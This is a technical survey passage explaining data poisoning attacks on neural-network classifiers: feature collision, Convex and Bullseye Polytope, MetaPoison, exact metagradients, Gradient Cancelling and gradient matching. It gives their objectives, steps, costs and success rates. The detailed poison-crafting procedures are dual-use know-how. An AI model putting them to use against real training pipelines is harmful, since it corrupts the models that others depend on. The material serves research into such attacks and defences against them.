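An attacker who does not have the victim's extractor could try to make each poison collide with the target on several surrogates at once. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, describe two problems with this. A collision requires hundreds or thousands of features to match on every surrogate, and the optimisation often achieves this by making the target visible in the poison. In one example, the outline of a fish appeared in photographs of hooks. The collision also tends to fail on networks other than the surrogates, because each network has its own feature space.

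Their alternative, Convex Polytope, places several poisons around the target, so the target can be some distance from all of them. A linear classifier, such as a network's last layer, assigns each class a convex region of feature space, meaning that the region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If a class's region contains all the poisons, it also contains everything between them, including the target. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse: if the target lies outside the shape that the poisons span, some linear classifier classifies every poison as labelled but gives the target a different label.

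With $P$ poisons $x_1,\dots,x_P$ and $m$ surrogates with extractors $\phi^{(1)},\dots,\phi^{(m)}$, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\{x_j\},\,\{c_j^{(i)}\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)-\sum_{j=1}^{P}c_j^{(i)}\phi^{(i)}(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2},\qquad c_j^{(i)}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{j=1}^{P}c_j^{(i)}=1,$$

while keeping each poison within the perturbation bound of its base image. The coefficients $c_j^{(i)}$ describe a weighted average of the poisons' features. The loss on a surrogate is zero when some weighted average equals the target's features, which is the same as saying that the target lies inside the shape. Dividing by the size of the target's vector stops a surrogate with large feature values from dominating the sum.

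The attacker alternates between updating the coefficients and updating the poisons. They first keep the poisons fixed and find the best coefficients for each surrogate. Then they keep the coefficients fixed, take one gradient step on the poisons' pixels and cut back any change that exceeds the bound. Zhu and colleagues ran up to 4,000 rounds. They also left on dropout, which disables neurons at random, so that each round used slightly different versions of the surrogates.

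The main test used eight victim models trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images, with only the last layer then retrained on 500 others. Five of the 500 were poisoned ship images, designed to make the victim classify a particular frog image as a ship. The attacker had 18 surrogate models of six architectures. Six victims shared an architecture with some of the surrogates but had different weights, and the other two had architectures that no surrogate had. Across 50 target frogs, Convex Polytope's success rate was near or above 50% for most victims, while feature collision's did not exceed 50% for any.

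The experimental setup helped the attacker, because the surrogates had learned from the same 48,000 images as the victims and Zhu and colleagues had tuned the victims' training to overfit the 500 images. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that the comparison with feature collision was also uneven, because Convex Polytope had a hard limit on pixel changes ($\varepsilon=25.5$) while feature collision had only a penalty.

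### Why the centre is safer than the edge

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found a weakness in the Convex Polytope objective. The loss reaches zero as soon as the target enters the polytope, so nothing pushes it further in. The target therefore tends to end up just inside the edge in the surrogates' feature spaces, and a small difference in the victim's feature space can put it outside.

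For example, suppose that the surrogate extracts two features and places three poisons at $(1,1)$, $(7,1)$ and $(4,7)$. A target at $(4,\,1.1)$ is inside this triangle, so the Convex Polytope loss is zero, but the target is only 0.1 from the bottom edge. A target at $(4,3)$, the mean of the three poisons, also has zero loss, but is at least 1.78 from every edge. Suppose the victim's extractor puts the poisons in the same places but each target 0.5 lower. The first target moves to $(4,\,0.6)$, outside the triangle, so a classifier whose boundary is the horizontal line at height 0.8 can give all three poisons the adversarial label and still classify the target correctly. The second target moves to $(4,\,2.5)$, still inside the triangle, so every linear classifier that fits the poisons misclassifies it.

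Bullseye Polytope fixes every coefficient at $1/P$, which makes the attacker's problem

$$\min_{\{x_j\}}\ \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)-\frac1P\sum_{j=1}^{P}\phi^{(i)}(x_j)\big\|^2}{\|\phi^{(i)}(x^t)\|^2},$$

with the same perturbation bound. The loss is now zero only when the mean of the poisons' features is exactly on the target. In the example, it is zero for the target at $(4,3)$ but positive for the one at $(4,\,1.1)$, where Convex Polytope would give the top poison less than 2% of the weight.

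Aghakhani and colleagues point out that feature collision differs from Convex Polytope with equal coefficients, contrary to Zhu and colleagues' description. If two poisons lie on opposite sides of the target, each at distance 1, their mean is on the target, so the Bullseye loss, which uses equal coefficients, is zero. Feature collision instead sums each poison's squared distance to the target, which gives 2 before any scaling, so it would pull both poisons onto the target.

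To test whether centring helped or whether any fixed coefficients would do, Aghakhani and colleagues compared equal coefficients with nine fixed but unequal sets. The more even sets generally did better, especially on victims with new architectures. When the coefficients were not fixed, those Convex Polytope found for five poisons were about as concentrated as an equal split among three.

Fixing the coefficients also removes the slowest part of the computation. Convex Polytope took 1,002 minutes on one graphics card to make five poisons with 18 surrogates, while Bullseye Polytope took 47 minutes. A variant of Bullseye Polytope that averages the features over three random dropout draws took 88 minutes. Its success rate, averaged over the course of the optimisation, was 7.44 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's when the extractor was frozen and 26.75 points higher when the victim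 fine-tuned every layer.

### Poison counts and other limits

Aghakhani and colleagues varied the number of poisons among the 500 fine-tuning images. These results are for a frozen extractor, after 800 rounds of optimisation:

| Poisons | Share of the fine-tuning data | Bullseye Polytope | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6% | 28.00% | not reported |
| 5 | 1.0% | 42.50% | 37.25% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 49.50% | not reported |
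| 10 | 2.0% | 57.75% | 51.25% |

Ten poisons took 7 minutes to make with Bullseye Polytope and 603 with Convex Polytope.

Adding poisons did not generally bring their mean closer to the target. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute the improvement to competition with the clean data. Attacks failed mainly when the victim's data included ordinary frogs whose features were close to the target frog's, and extra poisons were more likely to outnumber those frogs. The guarantee behind the polytope attacks also requires the victim to fit every poison, which often did not happen. With five poisons, the victims labelled only about 84% of them "ship".

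Unless the bound was very tight, it mattered less than the number of poisons. With five poisons, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 4.5% of attacks at a bound of about 2.5, 33% at about 7.6 and 42.5% at 25.5. Looser bounds helped little more. Success also depended somewhat on the choice of classes. The three-draw variant succeeded in 47.25% of attacks that passed frogs off as ships, the pair in the main experiments, and in 40.83% on average over all 90 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes.

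These rates depend heavily on how closely the surrogates resemble the victim. When the surrogates and victims shared no training images, the success rates of both polytope attacks fell to between 20% and 25%, and centring hardly helped. In the common benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues, where the attacker has a single surrogate, Bullseye Polytope's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 85% when the surrogate was the victim's own frozen extractor and 8.5% on other architectures.

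A real object will not look exactly like the attacker's photograph of it. The attacker can partly solve this problem by replacing the target's features in the Bullseye objective with the mean features of several photographs of the same object. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this on 14 cars photographed from all around. Using five views of a car instead of one raised the success rate on views the attacker had not used by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%, still with only five poisons.

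### Why the extractor has to stay nearly fixed

All three attacks place the poisons using a feature extractor that exists before the victim starts training. If the victim freezes this extractor, training can fit the poisons only by moving the last layer's boundary. If the victim fine-tunes every layer, training can also change the features until the poisons and the target are far apart. This change lowers the loss because it makes the poisons easier to classify as what they visibly are.

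Results from fine-tuning fit this explanation. When Zhu and colleagues applied Convex Polytope only to the features that enter the last layer, almost every attack on a fully fine-tuned victim failed. The success rate was zero on ResNet50, even though the surrogates included that architecture, and highest on ResNet18, which they did not include. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger networks generalise well enough to distinguish the target from the poisons. When they instead surrounded the target at several depths of each surrogate at once, adding up the losses, the success rate rose above 60% on every victim that shared an architecture with a surrogate. It remained very low on GoogLeNet, whose design differed more from the surrogates'. Bullseye Polytope did not transfer to GoogLeNet either.

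A network trained from scratch starts with random weights instead of a pretrained feature extractor, and it develops its features while learning that the poisons are, for example, dogs. The poisons look mostly like dogs, so the network can group them with the other dogs and may never place them near the target bird, even if they collided with it on the attacker's surrogate network. Huang and colleagues tried feature collision against networks trained from scratch, using poisoned dogs and target birds, and it never succeeded at any budget they tested.

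Depth seems to matter too, since Geiping and colleagues found that the collision and Bullseye objectives often worked against a six-layer network trained from scratch but hardly ever against an 18-layer one. Even so, these attacks can sometimes succeed against deep networks. In the common benchmark, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials on TinyImageNet, which has more classes and larger images than CIFAR-10, but in about 2% on CIFAR-10. Neither Schwarzschild and colleagues nor Aghakhani and colleagues establish why.

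Feature collision therefore works best against victims who build on public networks. Goldblum and colleagues describe an attacker who collects many standard public networks and makes poisons that collide with the target in the feature space of each one. The method also works for backdoors. The attacker gives a correctly labelled image the features of another image that carries the trigger, so the trigger never has to appear in the training data. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) applies this idea to speech classifiers, altering recordings of one class until their features match those of trigger-carrying recordings from another class. *SAGE* (2026), a method for cleaning poisoned training data, uses feature collision and Bullseye Polytope as test attacks, and in both cases assumes that the attacker knows the pretrained extractor.

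## Differentiating through the training run

Feature-space attacks need a feature extractor that stays nearly fixed, and the implicit gradient needs training to settle at a minimum. Neither condition usually holds when a victim trains a deep network from scratch. An attacker can avoid both requirements by treating the whole training run as one calculation. Each step computes new weights from the old weights and the data, using operations with known derivatives, so the attacker can apply the chain rule through every step to find how changing a poisoned pixel would change the final weights.

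### The chain of updates

In gradient descent with step size $\eta$, each training step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t,x_p),$$

where $L$ is the total training loss, including the loss on the poison $x_p$. The poison affects $\theta_{t+1}$ directly, through its own gradient at that step, and indirectly, because it has already changed $\theta_t$.

The earlier slope example shows how the two effects add up. The victim fits $y=wx$ to the clean points $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ and a poison at $(x,-1)$. If the poison is at $x=1$, the slope starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, each step replaces $w_t$ with $0.4w_t+0.4$. Writing $d_t$ for the derivative of $w_t$ with respect to $x$, the chain rule gives

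$$d_{t+1}=0.4\,d_t-0.1\,(2w_t+1).$$

The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the second is the poison's direct effect.

| Training steps | Slope | Gradient with respect to $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.560 | −0.220 |
| 3 | 0.624 | −0.300 |
| 5 | 0.660 | −0.368 |
| Until it converges | 0.667 | −0.389 |

The last gradient is the implicit gradient from earlier. If the victim stops after three steps, the exact gradient is −0.300 rather than the implicit gradient.

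This calculation carries the derivative forward from step to step, which is cheap when the attacker is adjusting one number. But 500 CIFAR-10 images contain about 1.5 million pixel values, and the forward method would need a separate derivative of every weight for each of them. Attackers therefore usually work backwards. Let $J$ be the attacker's objective, measured on the final weights $\theta_T$, and let $a_t$ be its gradient with respect to the weights at step $t$. The calculation starts from $a_T=\nabla_\theta J(\theta_T)$ and repeats

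$$a_t=(I-\eta H_t)\,a_{t+1},\qquad \frac{dJ}{dx_p}=-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}a_{t+1}^\top M_t.$$

$H_t$ and $M_t$ are the Hessian and the mixed derivative from the implicit gradient, evaluated at $\theta_t$ instead of at a minimum. One backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel of every poison. If training converges to a minimum, the two matrices stop changing and the sum approaches the implicit gradient.

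The difficulty is memory, because $H_t$ and $M_t$ depend on the weights at step $t$, so the backward pass needs all the intermediate weights, in reverse order. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) estimates that storing the result of every operation would take terabytes even for a toy network trained on MNIST. Storing only the weights after each step takes much less, but a billion weights at 32-bit precision still take 4 gigabytes per step, or 4 terabytes for 1,000 steps.

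### Running the training backwards

An attacker can save memory by storing only the final weights and recomputing the earlier ones by reversing the training. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, took this idea from research on tuning training settings such as the learning rate. At each backward step, the attacker computes the training gradient at the current weights and adds it to them instead of subtracting it, as training does.

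With plain gradient descent, this reversal is only approximate, because the original step used the gradient at the earlier weights. In the slope example, the second training step moves the slope from 0.4 to 0.56, but reversing it gives 0.496 instead of 0.4. Smaller training steps reduce the error. Muñoz-González and colleagues say an attacker can trace gradient descent with a fixed step size backwards. Engstrom and colleagues disagree, saying that even stochastic gradient descent without momentum is not reversible and that rounding errors cause trouble in practice.

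The method also lets the attacker stop training the surrogate early, because the gradient no longer depends on reaching a minimum. Muñoz-González and colleagues used between 60 and 200 training steps in most of their experiments. They optimised one poison at a time, starting from a mislabelled copy of a training example, and mostly aimed to reduce accuracy.

The attack worked well on small models. With 100 training emails, poisons that made up 15% of the data raised the error of two linear spam filters to as much as 30%. The error of a neural network with ten hidden neurons rose to as much as 25%. On MNIST, with 1,000 training images, poisons that made up less than 6% of the data almost doubled the error of a logistic regression. The same number of randomly mislabelled images had a much smaller effect. A more specific attack, with less than 4% of the data poisoned, raised the error on the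 digit 8 from about 20% to 50%, mostly by making the classifier misclassify 8s as 3s.

The attack barely affected a convolutional network with more than 450,000 weights. When Muñoz-González and colleagues added 10 poisons to 1,000 images of three digits, the network's error rose by an amount they did not consider significant. Under the same conditions, a logistic regression's error rose from 2% to 4.3%. They suggested that deep networks may be more resilient to poisoning, but they called the experiment a proof of concept, and they tested only one network, with about 1% of the training data poisoned.

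Researchers still differentiate through training when the models are small. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) poisons regression models using gradients computed through a fixed number of training steps. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) includes accuracy-degrading poisoning among its test problems, where one victim is a CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers.

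### MetaPoison: looking two steps ahead

Huang and colleagues' MetaPoison method made clean-label poisoning work on deep networks trained from scratch. It differentiates through only two training steps at a time, starting from many different points in training.

For a surrogate with current weights $\theta_0$, the attacker computes

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\eta\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0,X_p),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\eta\nabla_\theta L(\theta_1,X_p),$$

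where $X_p$ is the set of poisons, and then moves the poisons' pixels in the direction that lowers the adversarial loss at $\theta_2$. The attacker ignores whatever effect the poisons had on $\theta_0$.

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for stopping at two steps. First, earlier theoretical work shows that, under mild conditions, the error from looking only a few steps ahead shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. In the slope example, looking one step ahead from the fully trained slope gives a gradient of −0.233, and looking two steps ahead gives −0.327, close to the full gradient of −0.389. Numerical errors also build up with every extra step. Second, an exact gradient for one surrogate's run would overfit the poisons to that run.

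To make the poisons work at any stage of any run, MetaPoison uses 24 surrogates, each trained for a different number of epochs from 0 to 23. The attacker repeats the following procedure 60 times:

1. Copy each surrogate, train the copy for two steps on data that includes the poisons, and measure the adversarial loss.
2. Average the 24 losses, differentiate the average with respect to the poisons' pixels, update the poisons and cut back any change beyond the limits.
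3. Train each original surrogate for one more epoch, and restart any that has reached the end of its schedule from new random weights.

The number of surrogates mattered most. Poisons made with a single surrogate were ineffective, and success levelled off at about 24 surrogates. Restarting the surrogates raised the success rate from 51% to 60% across 100 victims. Looking two to nine steps ahead worked about equally well, but looking only one step ahead was clearly worse.

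The poisons did not flip the surrogates' predictions within two steps. In one test, the average adversarial loss fell from about 9 and levelled off at about 4, but the target gets the adversarial label only when this loss drops below zero. Victims trained on the same poisons did misclassify the target, because small effects accumulated over thousands of steps. The poisons also kept getting more effective against new victims long after the surrogates' loss had levelled off, so an attacker cannot judge them by that loss alone.

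### What MetaPoison achieved and what it cost

Huang and colleagues first tested their attack on Shafahi and colleagues' fine-tuning task, in which the victim retrains every layer of a trained CIFAR-10 network. About 25 poisons (0.05% of the training set) succeeded every time, without the watermark that feature collision had needed. Retraining moved the target's features across the decision boundary towards the poisons' class, although the poisons were not near the target in feature space, or even among other images of the target's class.

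The experiments on training from scratch used three kinds of network and two pairs of classes, with the aim of getting birds classified as dogs and airplanes as frogs. With 500 poisons (1% of CIFAR-10), the success rate was between 40% and 90% for every reported combination, and 72% for ResNet20 on the dog-bird pair. Success fell most steeply between 500 poisons and 50, though some attacks still worked with 5, and a single poisoned dog image occasionally worked against ResNet20. Each rate came from 60 victim networks, six for each of ten target images, and success varied widely from one target image to another.

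Several details of the set-up matter when comparing these rates with others. The perturbation bound was $\varepsilon=8$, but the attacker could also shift the image's colours within a separate small limit, so the total change to a pixel could exceed 8. The victim models in the main tests trained without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), and in one set of runs ResNet20 reached only about 80% accuracy on clean images.

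Huang and colleagues optimised 5,000 poisons together and, to test smaller budgets, gave the victim only a subset of them. In a separate check on one target, 500 poisons drawn from a larger set worked better than 500 optimised on their own. The researchers suggest that the larger set makes the optimisation easier, much as extra weights can make a network easier to train. This could help an attacker, since a scraper may collect only some of the poisons.

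The method works directly on the attacker's loss, so changing the goal only requires a different loss. With a budget of 10%, poisoned bird images made the model mislabel a target bird in every trial, although any wrong label counted as success. With the same budget, poisons spread over all ten classes gave a target bird a chosen wrong label 40–50% of the time, which could help an attacker when no single class has enough images to poison. Attempts to lower overall accuracy raised the error rate by only a few percentage points, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the many images the poisons had to affect at once.

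MetaPoison's main drawback was its cost. Huang and colleagues report about 6 hours on one graphics card for 500 poisons, and describe the cost as similar to feature collision's. Geiping and colleagues, who later developed a cheaper method, put it at 8,893 epochs of ordinary training:

$$3\times2\times60\times24+253=8{,}893.$$

The 3 stands for two look-ahead steps and one ordinary training step, each taking about an epoch, and the 2 for differentiating through them. The 60 is the number of updates to the poisons, and the 24 is the number of surrogates. The last term is the initial training of the surrogates. That term should be 276, the sum of the numbers from 0 to 23, which makes the total 8,916, but the difference is trivial. Either total is equivalent to training about 44 of the victims, which trained for 200 epochs each. That is feasible for a small network on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has about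 25 times as many training images, and they are larger. Geiping and colleagues consider the amount of computation prohibitive there.

### Exact metagradients

Engstrom and colleagues returned to differentiating through the whole run. They call the result a metagradient and compute it without approximating the training. Their version of the backward calculation covers any procedure made of differentiable steps. It follows the optimiser's full state $s_t$, which can include momentum as well as the weights. If the update is $s_{t+1}=h_t(s_t,z)$, where $z$ is the data the attacker can change, then

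$$A_t=A_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t(s_t,z)}{\partial s_t},\qquad \frac{dJ}{dz}=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}A_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t(s_t,z)}{\partial z},$$

starting from $A_T=\partial J/\partial s_T$. The formulas for gradient descent given earlier are a special case.

The REPLAY algorithm uses less memory by rerunning parts of the training. It fixes the data order and all other randomness, so the attacker can recover any state exactly by restarting from an earlier saved one. If training takes 1,000 steps, for example, the first run might save only the states at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900. To work backwards from the end, the attacker restarts from step 900 and saves every tenth state, then restarts from step 990 and saves every state. After differentiating through those last ten steps, the attacker deletes their states and repeats the process from step 980.

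The attacker holds at most about 30 states at a time instead of 1,000, and the restarts add up to roughly two extra training runs. In general, splitting each segment into $k$ parts takes memory proportional to $k\log_k T$, and the number of training runs grows only as $\log_k T$. Differentiating through a training step also takes more computation than the step itself. The approach still scales to large models, and Engstrom and colleagues used it to choose fine-tuning text for a language model with 2 billion weights.

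### Why the training has to be smooth

An exact gradient can still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the metagradients were often infinite and generally did not help. A tiny change to the data can greatly alter the course of training, so the derivative at one point may not predict the effect of a step large enough to matter.

They therefore measured how smoothly the trained weights respond to changes in the data. The test trains a network three times: on the original data, on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and on data shifted twice as far. If a weight goes up after the first shift and down after the second, a gradient measured at the start would have mispredicted its movement. The score compares the directions of each weight's two movements, gives more importance to weights that move further, and ranges from −1 to 1.

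They then searched variations of the training procedure for ones with high scores. Wider networks helped, as did scaling down the last layer's output. It also helped to place batch normalisation, which standardises the values inside the network, before the activation functions instead of after them. The smoothest procedures lost little accuracy. Metagradients were much better at increasing the validation loss when the procedure was smooth.

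### Lowering accuracy from 92% to 78%

Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients in an attack meant to lower the accuracy of ResNet-9, a small image network. The attacker knew the training set and the training procedure, and could replace 1,000 of the 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%). At each step of the attack, they trained a new network from random weights on newly shuffled data, computed the metagradient of its loss on validation images, and changed the poisons in the direction that raised the loss. Training a new network each time made the poisons less likely to overfit to one training run.

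Accuracy on separate test images fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean data. The drop of 14 percentage points was more than five times the percentage of training data that was poisoned. Earlier attacks on deep networks had struggled to reduce accuracy by more percentage points than the percentage of data they poisoned.

A real victim would have no reason to use the smoothed training procedure, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained a model on the same poisons with a corresponding ordinary procedure. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. The attacker needs smooth training to compute the poisons, but most of the damage remains when the victim trains normally. The two procedures were closely related and used the same dataset, so this test gives little evidence of how well the poisons would work against very different networks.

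The poisons were not clean-label. The attack could set pixels to any valid value, and the changes are plainly visible. It also optimised the labels, and could divide a label between several classes. A human who labelled the images would undo the label changes and would probably reject many of the images. The result therefore does not carry over to clean-label attacks. The experiment did not test whether metagradients would do as well under a bound such as $\varepsilon=8$, or how many poisons a metagradient attack would need to change a single prediction.

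### Gradient Cancelling: choosing the bad model first

Engstrom and colleagues compared their attack with Gradient Cancelling, which does not differentiate through training. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) describe this method in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. It splits the problem into two easier ones. The attacker first picks weights $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ that perform badly, then looks for poisons that would make training stop at those weights.

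To find the bad weights, Lu and colleagues mostly used an existing method that changes a trained network's weights directly, with a limit on the total change. The attacker then keeps $\theta_{\text{bad}}$ fixed and solves

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_P}\ \frac12\,\Big\|\sum_{\text{clean}}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta_{\text{bad}})+\sum_{j=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_j,y_j;\theta_{\text{bad}})\Big\|^2.$$

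The first sum is the clean data's pull away from the bad weights, which the poisons have to cancel. If the total is zero, the bad weights are a stationary point, so gradient descent does not move the model away from them. The attacker computes the first sum once and never has to retrain a surrogate while adjusting the poisons.

In the slope example, suppose the attacker wants a slope of 0.5. The gradient of the clean data's loss is −2.5 there, so the poison's gradient, $x(0.5x+1)$, must equal 2.5 to cancel it. That gives $x\approx1.45$, and fitting the line to all three points produces a slope of 0.5. For a slope of 0, the clean gradient is −5 and the poison has to be at $x=5$. An attacker limited to $x$ values between −2 and 2 cannot reach that slope with one poison.

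A neural network has many stationary points, so cancelling the gradient at the chosen bad weights does not guarantee that a victim who starts from random weights will reach them. Weights further from the clean model do more damage but are harder to reach, and Lu and colleagues derive a minimum budget for reaching a given model. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier makes it less confident without changing its predictions, and they found that this made the bad model easier to reach. On MNIST, with 3% as many poisons as clean images, targeting the halved weights increased the drop in a logistic regression's accuracy from 23 to 44 percentage points.

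### Why the two tests of Gradient Cancelling disagree

In Lu and colleagues' own tests, Gradient Cancelling lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 13.73 percentage points, from 94.95%. They again added poisons equal to 3% of the number of clean images, or about 1,050. TGDA, an attack from their earlier *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, lowered accuracy by 5.54 points. When Engstrom and colleagues ran Gradient Cancelling with a poison budget of 2.5%, accuracy fell by less than 1 point.

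Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their requirement that every poison be a valid image. Without this limit, a poison can have pixel values far below black or above white, which an ordinary image file cannot store. Such values can produce the large gradients needed to cancel those of the clean data, like the poison at $x=5$ in the slope example. The main results of Lu and colleagues appear to come from poisons without this limit.

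They did test the limit on MNIST by clipping the poisons to the range of the clean data:

| Victim on MNIST, with 3% as many poisons as clean images | Accuracy drop without clipping | Accuracy drop with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.79 points | 11.28 points |
| Three-layer network | 6.10 points | 3.25 points |
| Convolutional network | 9.55 points | 5.87 points |

Clipping therefore removed about 40–50% of the damage here. The same percentage reduction on CIFAR-10 would have left a drop of around 7 or 8 points, so clipping alone may not explain a drop of less than 1. The two CIFAR-10 tests also used different networks and training procedures. Lu and colleagues used the same random seed for every attack, so their figures do not show how much the result varies between runs. They also added poisons to the training set, whereas Engstrom and colleagues replaced clean images,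 but this difference probably matters little because replacing images made the attack only slightly stronger on MNIST.

The comparison may also have favoured the metagradient attack, which could change labels as well as pixels. Gradient Cancelling can optimise both, but in Lu and colleagues' experiments it changed only the pixels. The gap between a drop of 14 points and a drop of less than 1 may therefore partly reflect what each attack could change.

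## Matching the gradient of the attacker's goal

MetaPoison differentiates through training steps on 24 surrogates, which takes too much computation for large datasets. Geiping and colleagues developed gradient matching, which needs less computation because it uses one trained surrogate and never changes its weights. The method imitates the one-shot attack, in which the attacker puts the target into the training set with the adversarial label. Each time the victim trains on that mislabelled image, the weights move in a direction that makes the wrong label more likely. An attacker who cannot choose labels can try to alter correctly labelled images so that training on them moves the weights in a similar direction.

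### The objective

Write $g_{\text{adv}}$ for the gradient that the mislabelled target would contribute to training, and $g_{\text{poi}}$ for the sum of the poisons' gradients:

$$g_{\text{adv}}=\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x^t,y^{\text{adv}};\theta),\qquad g_{\text{poi}}=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x_i+\Delta_i,y_i;\theta).$$

The attacker keeps the surrogate's weights $\theta$ fixed and chooses the perturbations $\Delta$ to minimise

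$$\mathcal B(\Delta)=1-\frac{g_{\text{adv}}^\top\, g_{\text{poi}}}{\|g_{\text{adv}}\|\,\|g_{\text{poi}}\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. If the cosine is positive, a small enough gradient descent step on the poisons' loss also lowers the loss on the target with the wrong label.

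The cosine ignores the length of the gradients. Their length varies so much over a training run that no fixed set of poisons could match it throughout. When Geiping and colleagues minimised the squared distance between the gradients instead, the attack's success rate against a ResNet-18 fell from 91.25% to 61.25%. The squared distance worked better only for much thinner versions of the network.

The gradient has a component for every weight in every layer, whereas feature collision uses only the extractor's output. The poisons therefore do not have to be near the target in feature space, and Geiping and colleagues found that they were not.

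### A worked example

Consider a logistic regression with two weights, $w=(1,1)$, that puts an input $x$ in the positive class when its score $w\cdot x$ is above zero. For an example labelled negative, the loss is $\log(1+e^{w\cdot x})$ and its gradient is

$$\sigma(w\cdot x)\,x,\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The gradient points along the input. The factor $\sigma$ is near 1 when the model is confidently wrong about the example and near 0 when it is confidently right.

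The target $(1,2)$ has a score of 3, so the model classifies it as positive. The attacker wants it classified as negative. A copy of the target labelled negative would have the gradient $0.953\cdot(1,2)$, and one training step of size 1 on that copy would lower the target's score to −1.76.

The clean-label attacker starts instead from a genuine negative example, the base image $(-2,1)$. Its gradient points along $(-2,1)$, which is perpendicular to $(1,2)$, so the cosine is 0 and a training step on it leaves the target's score unchanged. Suppose the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.5. The best choice is $(-1.5,\,1.5)$, which has a score of 0 and therefore a factor of 0.5. The gradient is $(-0.75,\,0.75)$, and its cosine with the attacker's gradient is

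$$\frac{(-1.5)(1)+(1.5)(2)}{\sqrt{4.5}\,\sqrt{5}}=0.316.$$

One step of size 1 changes the weights to $(1.75,\,0.25)$ and lowers the target's score from 3 to 2.25.

The second step lowers the target's score by only 0.14, because the poison now has a score of −2.25 and its factor has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.10. The model already classifies the poison correctly and has little more to learn from it. Training on this poison alone would take about 1,800 steps to bring the target's score to zero. Five copies in the same batch would take the score from 3 to −0.75 in a single step, because all five contribute before the model has fitted any of them. In real training, the clean data also moves the weights, often in the opposite direction.

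The example also shows a limit specific to linear models. As long as the model classifies every poison as negative, the cosine between the poisons' combined gradient and the attacker's cannot exceed 0.316, however many poisons there are, because $(-1,1)$ is the closest direction to $(1,2)$ on the edge of the negative side. A deep network gives the attacker more freedom because a small change in pixels can alter the gradient in many layers at once.

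### Computing the poisons

The attacker needs a trained surrogate, which can be a public network, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose $P$ training images that already have the adversarial label.
2. Add a random perturbation within the bound to each of them.
3. Randomly shift, crop and sometimes flip the perturbed images, as a victim's data augmentation would, and compute $\mathcal B$.
4. Differentiate $\mathcal B$ with respect to the pixels, update the perturbations and cut back any change beyond the bound.
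5. Repeat the third and fourth steps 250 times.
6. Start again from new random perturbations until there are eight finished sets, and keep the set with the lowest $\mathcal B$.

To compute the pixel gradient, the attacker must differentiate a gradient, but only once per update and only for the poisoned images. With 500 poisons, 250 updates and eight starts, the attacker processes a million images, equivalent to 20 epochs of CIFAR-10. MetaPoison needs nearly 9,000 epochs. On ImageNet with a budget of 0.05%, the same number of updates and starts takes about one epoch. These figures exclude training the surrogate and the extra computation needed to differentiate twice.

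Geiping and colleagues' success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 40% when they stopped optimising after 50 updates instead of 250. The quality of the surrogate mattered more under a tight bound. At $\varepsilon=16$, a surrogate trained for 20 epochs could be good enough, but at $\varepsilon=8$ the attack kept improving as the surrogate trained for longer.

The attacker does not need the victim's whole training set. In one test on ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues made the poisons and then deleted a random half of the victim's training data, including some of the poisons. The attack still succeeded in all five runs. With 70% deleted, it succeeded in three of five.

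### When the adversarial loss must fall

Geiping and colleagues adapt a standard result about gradient descent to explain why a victim who trains normally ends up serving the attacker's goal. At training step $k$, let $\alpha_k$ be the step size, $g_k$ the gradient of the victim's whole training loss, $a_k$ the gradient of the adversarial loss and $\gamma_k$ the angle between them. Suppose the adversarial loss has a lower limit and its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\kappa$ as the weights move. Then one step changes the adversarial loss by at most

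$$-\alpha_k\,\|g_k\|\,\|a_k\|\cos\gamma_k+\alpha_k^2\,\kappa\,\|g_k\|^2.$$

The first term is the improvement from moving in a helpful direction, and the second allows for overshooting. The adversarial loss is therefore certain to fall if

$$\alpha_k\,\kappa<\beta\,\cos\gamma_k\,\frac{\|a_k\|}{\|g_k\|}$$

for some fixed $\beta<1$. (*Witches' Brew* prints the ratio of lengths upside down in the proposition, but its proof has it this way round.) If the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number from a certain step onwards, the gradient of the adversarial loss shrinks to zero.

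The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the logistic example, it guarantees a fall for steps shorter than about 0.5, but the step of size 1 also worked.

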